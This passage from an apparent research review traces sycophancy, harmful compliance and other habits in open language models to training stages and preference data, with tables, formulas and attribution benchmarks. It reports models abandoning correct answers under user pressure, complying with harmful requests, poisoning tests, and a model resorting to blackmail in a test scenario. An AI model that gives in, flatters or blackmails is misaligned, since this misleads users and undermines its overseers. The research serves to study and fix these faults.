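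The treatment, however, is the whole stage, including its data, training objective, learning rate and length, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the validating slice from that of the other 200,000 pairs. It also describes only one run, and another seed might give a different result. The effect also depends on earlier training, so the same preference pairs might change the model more or less if the SFT data were different or if the pairs came first.

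### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints from three open model families on three tests, all scored as percentages. SycEval, the rebuttal test, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with users who describe themselves and their views, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often a model's advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a problem.

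| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
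| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the model does after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those increases are in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy and that most of the behavior comes from pre-training and SFT.

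The 92% figure measures how sycophantic the model already was after SFT, not how much SFT contributed. On SycEval, SFT lowered OLMo's score by 18 points and preference training raised it by 3. Yet the SFT checkpoint's score is still 95% of the score after preference training, and the base model's is 123%. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. For Tülu 3 on the opinion test, it is 92%, but it falls to 83% if we count only agreement above the neutral 50%.

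The evidence that SFT increases sycophancy is strongest on ELEPHANT, where scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. But the base models received plain text prompts instead of a chat format, and only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent and relevant. The table counts only those responses. Counting all of them would change the rise for OLMo from 31 points to 47.

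Skipping a checkpoint can also change the result. SmolLM3 went through an extra stage of training on reasoning data between pre-training and SFT. Its SycEval score was 24.5% just before SFT, so SFT appears to have raised it by 29 points, although the table shows a fall of 12.5 points because it compares the SFT model with the base model. OLMo's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

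### Scoring datasets by a direction inside the model

To look for the data responsible, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activates a "sycophancy direction" in the final model. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and recorded the model's internal activations for the answer that agrees and the answer that disagrees. The average difference between the two gives the direction v. The score of a training example x is then

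s(x) = (a(x) − μ)·v

where a(x) is the average activation over the example's text, μ is the average over all the training data they scored, and v has length 1.

SFT and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. SFT also involved 7 to 43 times as many exposures to examples as preference training. Yang and colleagues say this suggests that models are most exposed to sycophantic data during SFT, but they describe the scores as "not in and of themselves causally definitive".

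Two findings support that caution. OLMo's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematical word problems, such as one about a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report, and it is hard to see how these would teach a model to give in. Adding the direction to OLMo's activations also has little effect. It raised a sycophancy rating by 0.8 points out of 100, with a standard error of 3.4, compared with 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3.

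The average score of preference data is also a poor indicator of DPO's effect, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, but preference training lowered the SycEval score in two of them. RLVR data could not be scored because the developers release only prompts and rewards, so the method cannot be applied to the stage that most increased OLMo's agreement with opinions.

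### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the rate at which a model changes its answers mixes two quantities. One is how far the user's claim moves the model, and the other is how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measure both with multiple-choice questions, where a model's lead is

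lead = log p(its own answer) − log p(the answer the user suggests)

The "push" is the lead without the suggestion minus the lead with it. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. For example, a push of 3 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 2 but not one with a lead of 6. The second model looks less sycophantic, even though the suggestion reduced both leads by the same amount.

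Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Post-training (all training after pre-training) increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20. A low rate of changed answers may therefore show only that a model has become firmer in its answers, which also makes the wrong ones harder to correct.

They found two behaviors with different origins. When the claim comes before the question, as in "I think the answer is B", base models already defer to it, and they give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Post-training changed the strength of these effects but rarely changed which kind of suggestion had the larger effect. In ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion on four datasets, the released models matched their base models in 196 of 200 cases.

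The tendency to give up an answer when challenged arises mostly in post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested usually kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In Tülu 3, this behavior was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage after SFT, although the model's leads for its first answers grew too. There is no measurement of SFT's own effect in OLMo 2 because the base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

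Comparing models at equal firmness changes the estimand, because post-training makes models firmer and the comparison excludes any change in sycophancy that comes through firmness. This suits a researcher who wants to know how much weight a model gives to users' claims, but a developer who wants users to receive fewer wrong answers needs the unadjusted sycophancy rate.

### Why the studies disagree about preference training

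The SycEval score rose 3 points between the two OLMo 3 checkpoints, whereas Blank and colleagues found a 20-point rise between the same two. Because the checkpoints are the same, seed noise and training data cannot explain the difference, so it must come from the measurement.

Blank and colleagues averaged their rates of 12% and 32% over objections that do not name another answer. They also tested six objections that name a wrong answer, such as "No, the answer is B. Correct yourself immediately." Every SycEval rebuttal to a correct answer also names a wrong answer.

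| Test | OLMo 3 7B, SFT → DPO | Tülu 3 8B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, SycEval, wrong answer named | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |

When the two studies use a similar kind of objection, they largely agree that DPO barely changed OLMo's behavior. In Blank and colleagues' version, the SFT checkpoint already gave in almost every time, so the rate could hardly have risen. When the objection names no answer, the SFT checkpoint's rate is only 40% of the later rate, far below Yang and colleagues' 92%.

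A ceiling cannot explain the small rise on SycEval, because the SFT checkpoint kept about 40% of its correct answers. But SycEval lets the model write a full response, whereas Blank and colleagues required a single letter. It also presents half of its wrong claims before the question, so its score combines the two behaviors that Yao and colleagues separate. The score is also an average over subjects, and OLMo's rose by 6.6 points on mathematics but fell by 4.5 on medicine.

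Small changes in wording moved the effect of DPO on OLMo between zero and 49 points across Blank and colleagues' 11 objections that name no answer. Their average of 19 points therefore depends on which objections they chose, and a developer should weight the objections by how often real users make them.

The choice of metric explains the conflict over OLMo, but the training recipe also matters. DPO lowered Tülu 3's rate on all three tests in the table. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu's SFT checkpoint on OLMo's preference data, its rate on objections that name no answer rose from 11.4% to 28.6%. They attribute this increase largely to the models that wrote the responses. Preference training can therefore raise or lower the same behavior from the same starting point, and no single stage is responsible for sycophancy in general.

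Neither study measured how firmly OLMo 3 holds its answers. DPO may have made the model react more strongly to objections or hold its answers less firmly, and either change could explain the 12% and 32%.

### A stage's effect on the finished model

The change during an early stage can differ from that stage's effect on the finished model. Suppose the sycophancy rate is 10% after pre-training, 30% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Comparing checkpoints shows a 20-point increase during SFT. But if applying DPO directly to the base model would have produced a rate of 30%, SFT raised the finished model's rate by only 2 points.

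*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* takes this second quantity as its estimand. The potential outcome Y(0) is the behavior of a model that skips every update in one stage but still goes through the later stages. For the last stage, the effect is simply the difference between the last two checkpoints. For an earlier stage, Y(0) requires a model that nobody has trained, so the paper estimates the effect from records of the original run. Leaving out momentum, the estimate for stage S is

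∇m(θ_K)ᵀ·Σ_(t in S) P_t·(θ_(t+1) − θ_t)

The term in parentheses is the change that training step t made to the parameters. As in unrolling, P_t carries this change forward to the final step K, multiplying it by I − η_k(H_k + λI) for each later step k. The gradient of m then converts the result into a change in behavior. η_k is the learning rate, H_k is the curvature, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero. Unlike unrolling, the estimate follows whole updates instead of single examples. The full version also tracks momentum, the part of each step that carries over from earlier ones.

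The estimate assumes that the loss is smooth, training is stable, and skipping the stage would change the parameters only a little. The paper's upper bound on the error grows with the square of the changes made during the stage and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Early stages are therefore the hardest to assess, although developers need estimates for them most.

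Adding up the effects of single steps can also give a badly wrong estimate for a long stage, as can adding up the influence of single examples, because the remaining steps largely make up for a missing one. Suppose each step of plain gradient descent moves a parameter 10% of the remaining way to its optimum. Fifty steps cover 99% of the distance, but the effects of leaving out each step add up to only 3%.

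The paper tested the method by retraining models without one of three stages. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These correlations show that the method often identifies which examples a stage affected most. However, they would be the same if every estimate were too small by the same factor, as in the fifty-step case.

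To test the direction of the effects, the researchers divided the fine-tuning of a Gemma 3 model to detect toxic comments into ten stages. They estimated how much each stage taught the model to rely on mentions of race, gender or religion. Retraining without the three stages with the highest estimates reduced this reliance, and retraining without the two with negative estimates increased it. The method was less successful at finding poisoned images when they were spread evenly over all the batches, because every batch looked much the same.

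None of these tests covered the sequence of pre-training, SFT and DPO. The method also needs a detailed record of the run, assumes a simpler optimizer than AdamW and requires curvature calculations that may take too much compute for a large model. For OLMo, the developer could instead run DPO and RLVR directly on the base model and compare the result with the released model. This would take only one new run, but a model without SFT might not answer questions clearly enough for anyone to measure its sycophancy.

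## Filtering, relabeling and regenerating post-training data

Comparing checkpoints can show that a training stage changed a model, but not which examples in that stage caused the change. The most direct way to find out is to change the examples and train again. Researchers have removed suspected examples, swapped the labels in preference pairs, and had different models write the responses.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

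Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a fault that appeared during the DPO stage of OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. The SFT model and the DPO model trained from it both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO model complied in 95% of attempts, while the SFT model still refused. Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had similar effects.

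To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refuses and the DPO model complies. They ran both models' responses through the SFT model and compared its internal activations:

behavior vector = average over prompts of [a(DPO model's response) − a(SFT model's response)]

pair vector = a(chosen response) − a(rejected response)

Here a is the average activation at one layer over the whole response. Each pair's score is the cosine between its vector and the behavior vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Like the DPO loss, the score depends on the difference between the two responses. The highest-scoring pairs had harmful prompts, with a chosen response that complied and a rejected one that refused.

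The researchers then removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. On 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Swapping not only removes the pairs' original effect but also trains the model on the opposite preference, so only the 63% drop estimates the pairs' original contribution. Filtering did not noticeably affect performance on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

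Two other rankings did less well than the activation method at this scale, though both beat it when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, and the other adapted the gradient method LESS to DPO. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the activation method, once the behavior vector was ready, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

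Twenty language models wrote the responses. Dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four suspect models reduced the behavior by 84%, the largest effect. If the 20 models contributed equally, this removed about 37% of the pairs, so some of the reduction may come from having less data. The ranking methods also differed in which four models to drop.

### Sycophancy and the models that wrote the pairs

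The same approach failed for sycophancy in OLMo 3, where the cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In half of the preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, wrote every rejected one. Blank and colleagues trained on this half alone and got a higher sycophancy rate than the released DPO model's. Training on the other half, which GPT-4.1 judged, produced less than half of the original increase in sycophancy.

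They then kept the prompts from the Qwen half and replaced the responses. Nine models from three families served as teachers, meaning the models that write the responses, and the researchers trained 15 new students from OLMo's SFT checkpoint. Each student learned from two teachers in the same family, one for the chosen responses and one for the rejected ones. The predictor was

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen responses and s_R is the rate of the other teacher. It accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The original labels gave a rate of 35%, and reversing them gave 0.6%, well below the 12% of the SFT checkpoint.

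The table shows three pairs of teachers in both directions, using the rates in the paper's appendix, which gives 38.1% for the original labels.

| Teacher for chosen responses | Teacher for rejected responses | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
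| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The student in the top row gives in almost three times as often as its more sycophantic teacher, so it can't simply be imitating that teacher. The OLMo 2 teachers give in far more often than the Qwen teachers, but their rates differ less in relative terms, and their students stayed near the SFT rate.

The 0.6% rate applies only to objections that name no alternative answer. When the objection named a wrong answer, the student with reversed labels still gave in 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the student with the original labels. Reversing the labels also cut the student's accuracy on the full multiple-choice test from 58% to 39%, partly because the student often failed to give a readable answer. The sycophancy test partly avoids this problem by using only questions that all 49 models in the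 study answer correctly, but most of these are easy.

Because the researchers chose the teachers, the experiment is strong evidence that the choice of teachers matters. It is weaker evidence that the teachers' sycophancy is the reason, since a larger teacher also differs in style and ability. For the 16 pairs of teachers in the appendix, the log-ratio of the teachers' sizes accounts for about 82% of the variation between students, compared with about 77% for the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates. The two OLMo 2 rows support the sycophancy explanation, because the smaller teacher is more sycophantic and choosing its responses gave the higher rate. The Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B rows are evidence against it, because choosing the larger teacher's responses raised the student's rate to 24.5% even though that teacher is slightly less sycophantic. More pairs in which the larger teacher is less sycophantic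 would help separate the explanations.

The prompts are not the main cause of the sycophancy. After its own preference training, Tülu 3 had a sycophancy rate of 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and the rate was 27.0%. They recommend using teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or a judge that selects responses from a large pool of models.

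### Why DPO amplifies the difference between teachers

Suppose someone sees two responses to a prompt, y and y′, and knows that teacher C wrote one and teacher R wrote the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C wrote y is

p_C(y)·p_R(y′) / [p_C(y)·p_R(y′) + p_C(y′)·p_R(y)] = σ( ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)] − ln[p_C(y′)/p_R(y′)] )

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher gives to a response. DPO fits exactly this kind of formula, in which the probability of being chosen depends on the difference between two scores. If C always writes the chosen response, the score that best explains the labels is therefore ln(p_C/p_R). A student that learned it perfectly would have

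π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·[p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)]^(1/β)

Any behavior that C shows more often than R becomes more common in the student, even if both show it rarely, while behaviors they show equally often are unaffected. Reversing the labels inverts the ratio. Blank and colleagues approximate the ratio in the formula with the ratio of sycophancy rates.

This argument covers only prompts like those in the training data, which almost never include a user's objection. To explain the sycophancy, we also have to assume that the student generalizes from how the teachers differ on ordinary prompts to how they differ when a user objects. The teacher experiments fit that assumption but don't explain why it holds.

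Blank and colleagues tested how much the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters by changing the training objective. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other objectives that use both desirable and undesirable responses gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, although the student with the highest rate gave no readable answer about half the time. Imitation therefore seems to explain some of the rise, and contrast the rest.

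Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a different route, through the people who label the data. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict people's choices and then trains the assistant to earn high rewards. They prove that, for an idealized version of this training,

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(k·r)) / E[e^(k·r)]

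Here A is 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, r is the reward, and k is how strongly training optimizes the reward. The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement increases if agreeing responses get higher rewards on average than other responses. If the starting model almost never agrees, there is little variation for training to amplify.

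In their analysis, only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response can tilt the reward toward agreement. With weak optimization, the direction of the tilt depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, so a few pairs where they overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many where they mildly prefer agreement.

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt by using public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions that state a user's mistaken belief. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

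This account does not fit the OLMo 3 data. Blank and colleagues had the language model Sonnet 5 rate every pair without telling it which response was chosen. It found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, such pairs should make a model less sycophantic. Annotators' tastes could still matter in data that people label, and the contrast between teachers could matter where a fixed rule supplies the labels. A developer would correct the labels in the first case and change the teachers in the second.

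### Searching for sycophantic pairs

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the pairs that cause the sycophancy. They repeated Xiao and Aranguri's method, building the behavior vector from the difference between the SFT and DPO models' responses on the sycophancy test. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

Another method, logit-linear selection, uses a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the conversation, to describe the behavior. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), for example, uses "You really love owls" to select pairs from ordinary preference datasets. The method gives each pair a weight:

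w = [log p(y_c|x, s) − log p(y_c|x)] − [log p(y_r|x, s) − log p(y_r|x)]

Here s is the system prompt, and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is high if the prompt raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Training on such pairs should push the student to act as though it had received the prompt. Blank and colleagues also divided the weight by the combined length of the two responses.

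The prompt chosen from 12 candidates began "You yield to social pressure" and raised the SFT model's rate of changed answers from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. A prompt that simply called the model "extremely sycophantic" had almost no effect, so the method depends heavily on the wording.

The researchers then trained students on the 25,000 pairs with the highest weights and compared them with students trained on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo's own training settings, the sycophancy rates were the same. With the more aggressive settings that the method's inventors used, the top-weighted pairs raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points over the random pairs. Removing the top 25,000 pairs from the dataset did not reduce sycophancy.

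The method does work on other data. Blank and colleagues found a clear increase when they selected pairs from Tulu 2.5, a preference dataset that does not rely on one strong and one weak teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that 25,000 pairs selected from the 740,000 in Tulu 2.5 made several student models more sycophantic than a random subset did. The method may have failed on OLMo's Qwen pairs because the same two teachers produced every pair, so the pairs differ little in what they contribute.

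The size of the dataset matters more than the choice of pairs.

| Random pairs from the Qwen half | Student's sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs produce the same effect as the full 260,000. Even if all 60,000 pairs the researchers filtered out had come from the Qwen half, that half would still have had 65,000 pairs, enough to produce most of the increase.

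However, success with a random subset does not by itself prove that the cause is spread over the whole dataset. In Lin and colleagues' poisoning test, random halves of the data were also enough, although only 50 images caused the effect. The stronger evidence is that selected pairs did no better than random ones and that changing the teachers had a large effect.

### Filtering supervised fine-tuning data

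Rosser and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in SFT, in a study published on the Alignment Forum. Repeating OLMo 3's full SFT stage would have taken too much compute, so they ran a smaller version. They started from the model just before SFT and trained a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole model, on 25,000 examples (about 1% of the data).

They studied seven behaviors that were more common after this training:

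- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

For each behavior, they ranked the examples in four ways. The first used a probe, a simple classifier, to score the model's activations. The second compared the shift in activations that training caused on each example with the shift on prompts that bring out the behavior. The third used influence scores from EK-FAC, and the fourth used ratings of every example by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then removed the top 10% or 25%, trained again, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

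Refusal was the only behavior that filtering clearly reduced. For the others, the methods generally did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings are valid. References to ethical frameworks dropped sharply in one run, but that run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

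Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, since a method that fails in every test might simply be a bad method. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, and they used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
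|---|---|---|
| No removal | — | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked when half the dataset contained an obvious cause. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, even though it removed more risky examples than the activation method. Passing this control shows that a method isn't broken, but the method could still be too weak to find the source of a broad habit in ordinary data, which is much harder.

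Training on other slices of the data gave better evidence that the cause was widespread. A model trained only on coding problems acquired most of the behaviors, though it used less bold text, validated feelings less often and did not refuse more than before. Refusals returned when the researchers added the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal therefore depended on an identifiable group of examples, but the other behaviors could arise from data with no apparent connection to them.

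Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had these behaviors before SFT and that almost any SFT data brings the behaviors out by making it act as an assistant. Their starting model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their training and 98% for the released model. Starting its reasoning with "Okay," alone closed the whole gap for some behaviors. When they began from an earlier checkpoint trained on less assistant-like text, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But their training run was small, so its effects may differ from those of the full SFT stage.

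The result for bold text is also in dispute. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training data and found that the model used bold just as often. A reader who tried a quick replication replied that removing them from the right examples, and not only from the coding data, did reduce the use of bold. The reader also found that the starting model used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original study. The questions may have differed, so the replication is not conclusive. Another reply compared the study to an experiment in which a planted preference remained after the removal of every example that seemed to express it.

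### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) is a report on why removal can fail when replacement succeeds.

Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it often resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To study these two habits, the researchers trained the pre-SFT version of the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, with responses from different teachers.

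With the same prompts, both habits appeared when a newer Gemini model wrote the responses but not when the researchers used the original OLMo responses, so the responses must have caused the difference. A third behavior, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the responses.

The team then changed the responses to selected prompts. For doubts about the date, they selected the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's to the rest made the model doubt the date, and the reverse removed this habit. But the habit barely changed when they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

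The cause therefore looks concentrated in the date prompts when their responses are replaced, but diffuse when the prompts are removed. The other Gemini responses are apparently enough to teach the habit without the date prompts, whereas replacing the responses to those prompts teaches the model a competing way to handle dates. Google DeepMind notes that attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a little data, which suits behaviors that depend on a few examples but not those that any sufficiently large subset can produce.

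### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Attribution to individual examples works best when a small group has a much larger effect than the rest and the remaining data can't produce the same effect. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and refusal in Rosser and Lee's model fit this description reasonably well. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a planted case in which preference pairs that mentioned goblins led a model to mention goblins in about half of its responses. The researchers found the pairs and removed the effect. It also describes a naturally occurring fault, in which DPO taught the model to invent web links on sensitive topics. The researchers identified the relevant pairs, but their interventions only partly reduced the behavior.

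Many datasets probably lie between the two extremes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and got misaligned answers to about 45% of unrelated questions. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each filter, which makes chance a less likely explanation for these modest differences.

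All the examples gave bad advice, and a random 5% of them was enough to produce about the same misalignment as the full set, but some examples still mattered more than others. Influence scores can therefore show which examples matter most without offering a way to remove the behavior. An example's effect also depends partly on the model being trained. For career and educational advice, rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated.

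For OLMo 3's sycophancy, the effective treatment seems to be a property of the whole dataset, namely which two models wrote the responses and which model's responses were always preferred. Removing one pair has almost no effect because all the others contain the same contrast. Changing the teacher for every pair, however, can move the sycophancy rate by more than 30 points.

A regression on the same pairs would have given the wrong sign for the effect of training on sycophancy. Suppose an analyst predicted which response was chosen using only whether it endorsed a false premise. The endorsing response won 10.6% of the time, so its estimated log-odds would be ln(0.106/0.894), or about −2.1. The analyst would correctly report that the labels penalize agreement with false claims, and might conclude that training on them reduces sycophancy. Double machine learning could make the estimate more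 precise, but it would still describe the labels and not the trained model.

Adding the teachers' identities to the regression would not solve the problem, because in the Qwen half the teacher predicts the label perfectly, which violates positivity. Matching test prompts within the finished model would not help either, because an effect that all prompts share cancels out. The teachers vary only between training runs, so Blank and colleagues had to train new students before they could fit a regression.

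For harmful compliance in OLMo 2, the same kind of regression might have been more useful. An analyst who coded each response as complying or refusing could have found the pairs in which compliance with a harmful request was preferred. But the dataset contains many pairs in which refusal was preferred, so the average could have been close to zero or even favored refusal. The developer could not have learned from either result that removing 8% of the pairs would cut harmful responses by 63%.

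## Benchmarks and a fair test of the causal estimators

A regression on OLMo 3's preference labels would have suggested that training on the data reduces sycophancy, and only retraining showed that it increases sycophancy. Before acting on an estimate, a developer needs to know how often the method is right. Researchers usually check this with a benchmark, a set of cases with known answers. The main benchmarks for data attribution test gradient methods and text search, but not matching, instrumental variables or double machine learning.

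### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed judging an attribution method by how well it predicts the results of retraining. The tester draws m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset S is the sum of the scores it gave to the examples in it:

g(S) = Σ_(i in S) τ_i

Here τ_i is the score of example i. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured outputs of the m models. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Testers calculate it for each test example and then average the results. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough.

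In this invented example, a method scores four slices of data, A to D, as 4, 2, 1 and 0. Four models each train on two of these slices.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Measured sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 20% |
| A and C | 5 | 22% |
| B and D | 2 | 14% |
| C and D | 1 | 13% |

Spearman's formula is 1 − 6·Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The top two subsets are swapped and the others are ranked correctly, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

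### What the score leaves out

A rank correlation ignores the size of effects. The method predicts that replacing slice D with slice A in the last subset will add 4 points, but the measured rate rises by 9. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the correlation at 0.8, even though the method would then predict a rise of only 0.04 points.

The linear datamodeling score can also stay high when a slice's score has the wrong sign. Because all the subsets are the same size, subtracting 3 from every slice's score lowers all the predictions equally and leaves their order unchanged. Slice B would then have a score of −1, and a developer would conclude that it reduces sycophancy, but the linear datamodeling score would still be 0.8. Matlin and colleagues warn that rank correlations can hide both reversed signs and near-zero effects, and recommend reporting sign, size and rank separately.

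The benchmarks also don't measure how well a method estimates its own uncertainty. A method that reports an effect of 4 points with an accurate margin of error gets the same score as one that reports only the 4 points. This matters for the causal estimators because a standard error is one of the main things they add.

The prediction is a plain sum of the examples' scores, so it also misses interactions between examples. Random subsets seldom expose this. If any one of ten preference pairs is enough to teach a habit, a random half of the data leaves out all ten only once in 1,024 draws. A method that gave all ten a score of zero would lose almost no accuracy on these subsets, even though deleting all ten would remove the habit.

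Large slices have a similar problem. A random half of OLMo's 260,000 pairs contains about 30,000 of the 60,000 validating pairs, with a standard deviation of 107. If the whole slice adds 20 points to the sycophancy rate, a difference of 107 pairs changes the rate by about 0.04 points, far less than seed noise. A high score on such subsets is therefore little evidence about the slice. The tester can avoid this by including or excluding whole slices, as in the example.

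### DATE-LM and its simple baselines

Retraining hundreds of large language models is rarely feasible. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if it were, it would not show whether attribution scores are useful in practice. The benchmark tests the scores on three practical tasks.

- **Selecting training data.** Methods choose web pages for a model with a billion parameters, or instruction examples for Llama 3 8B.
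- **Finding toxic or biased examples.** Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed into 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples.
- **Tracing facts.** Methods look for the training examples behind a factual answer. The researchers changed names in those examples, such as Microsoft to Google, so that matching words would no longer be enough.

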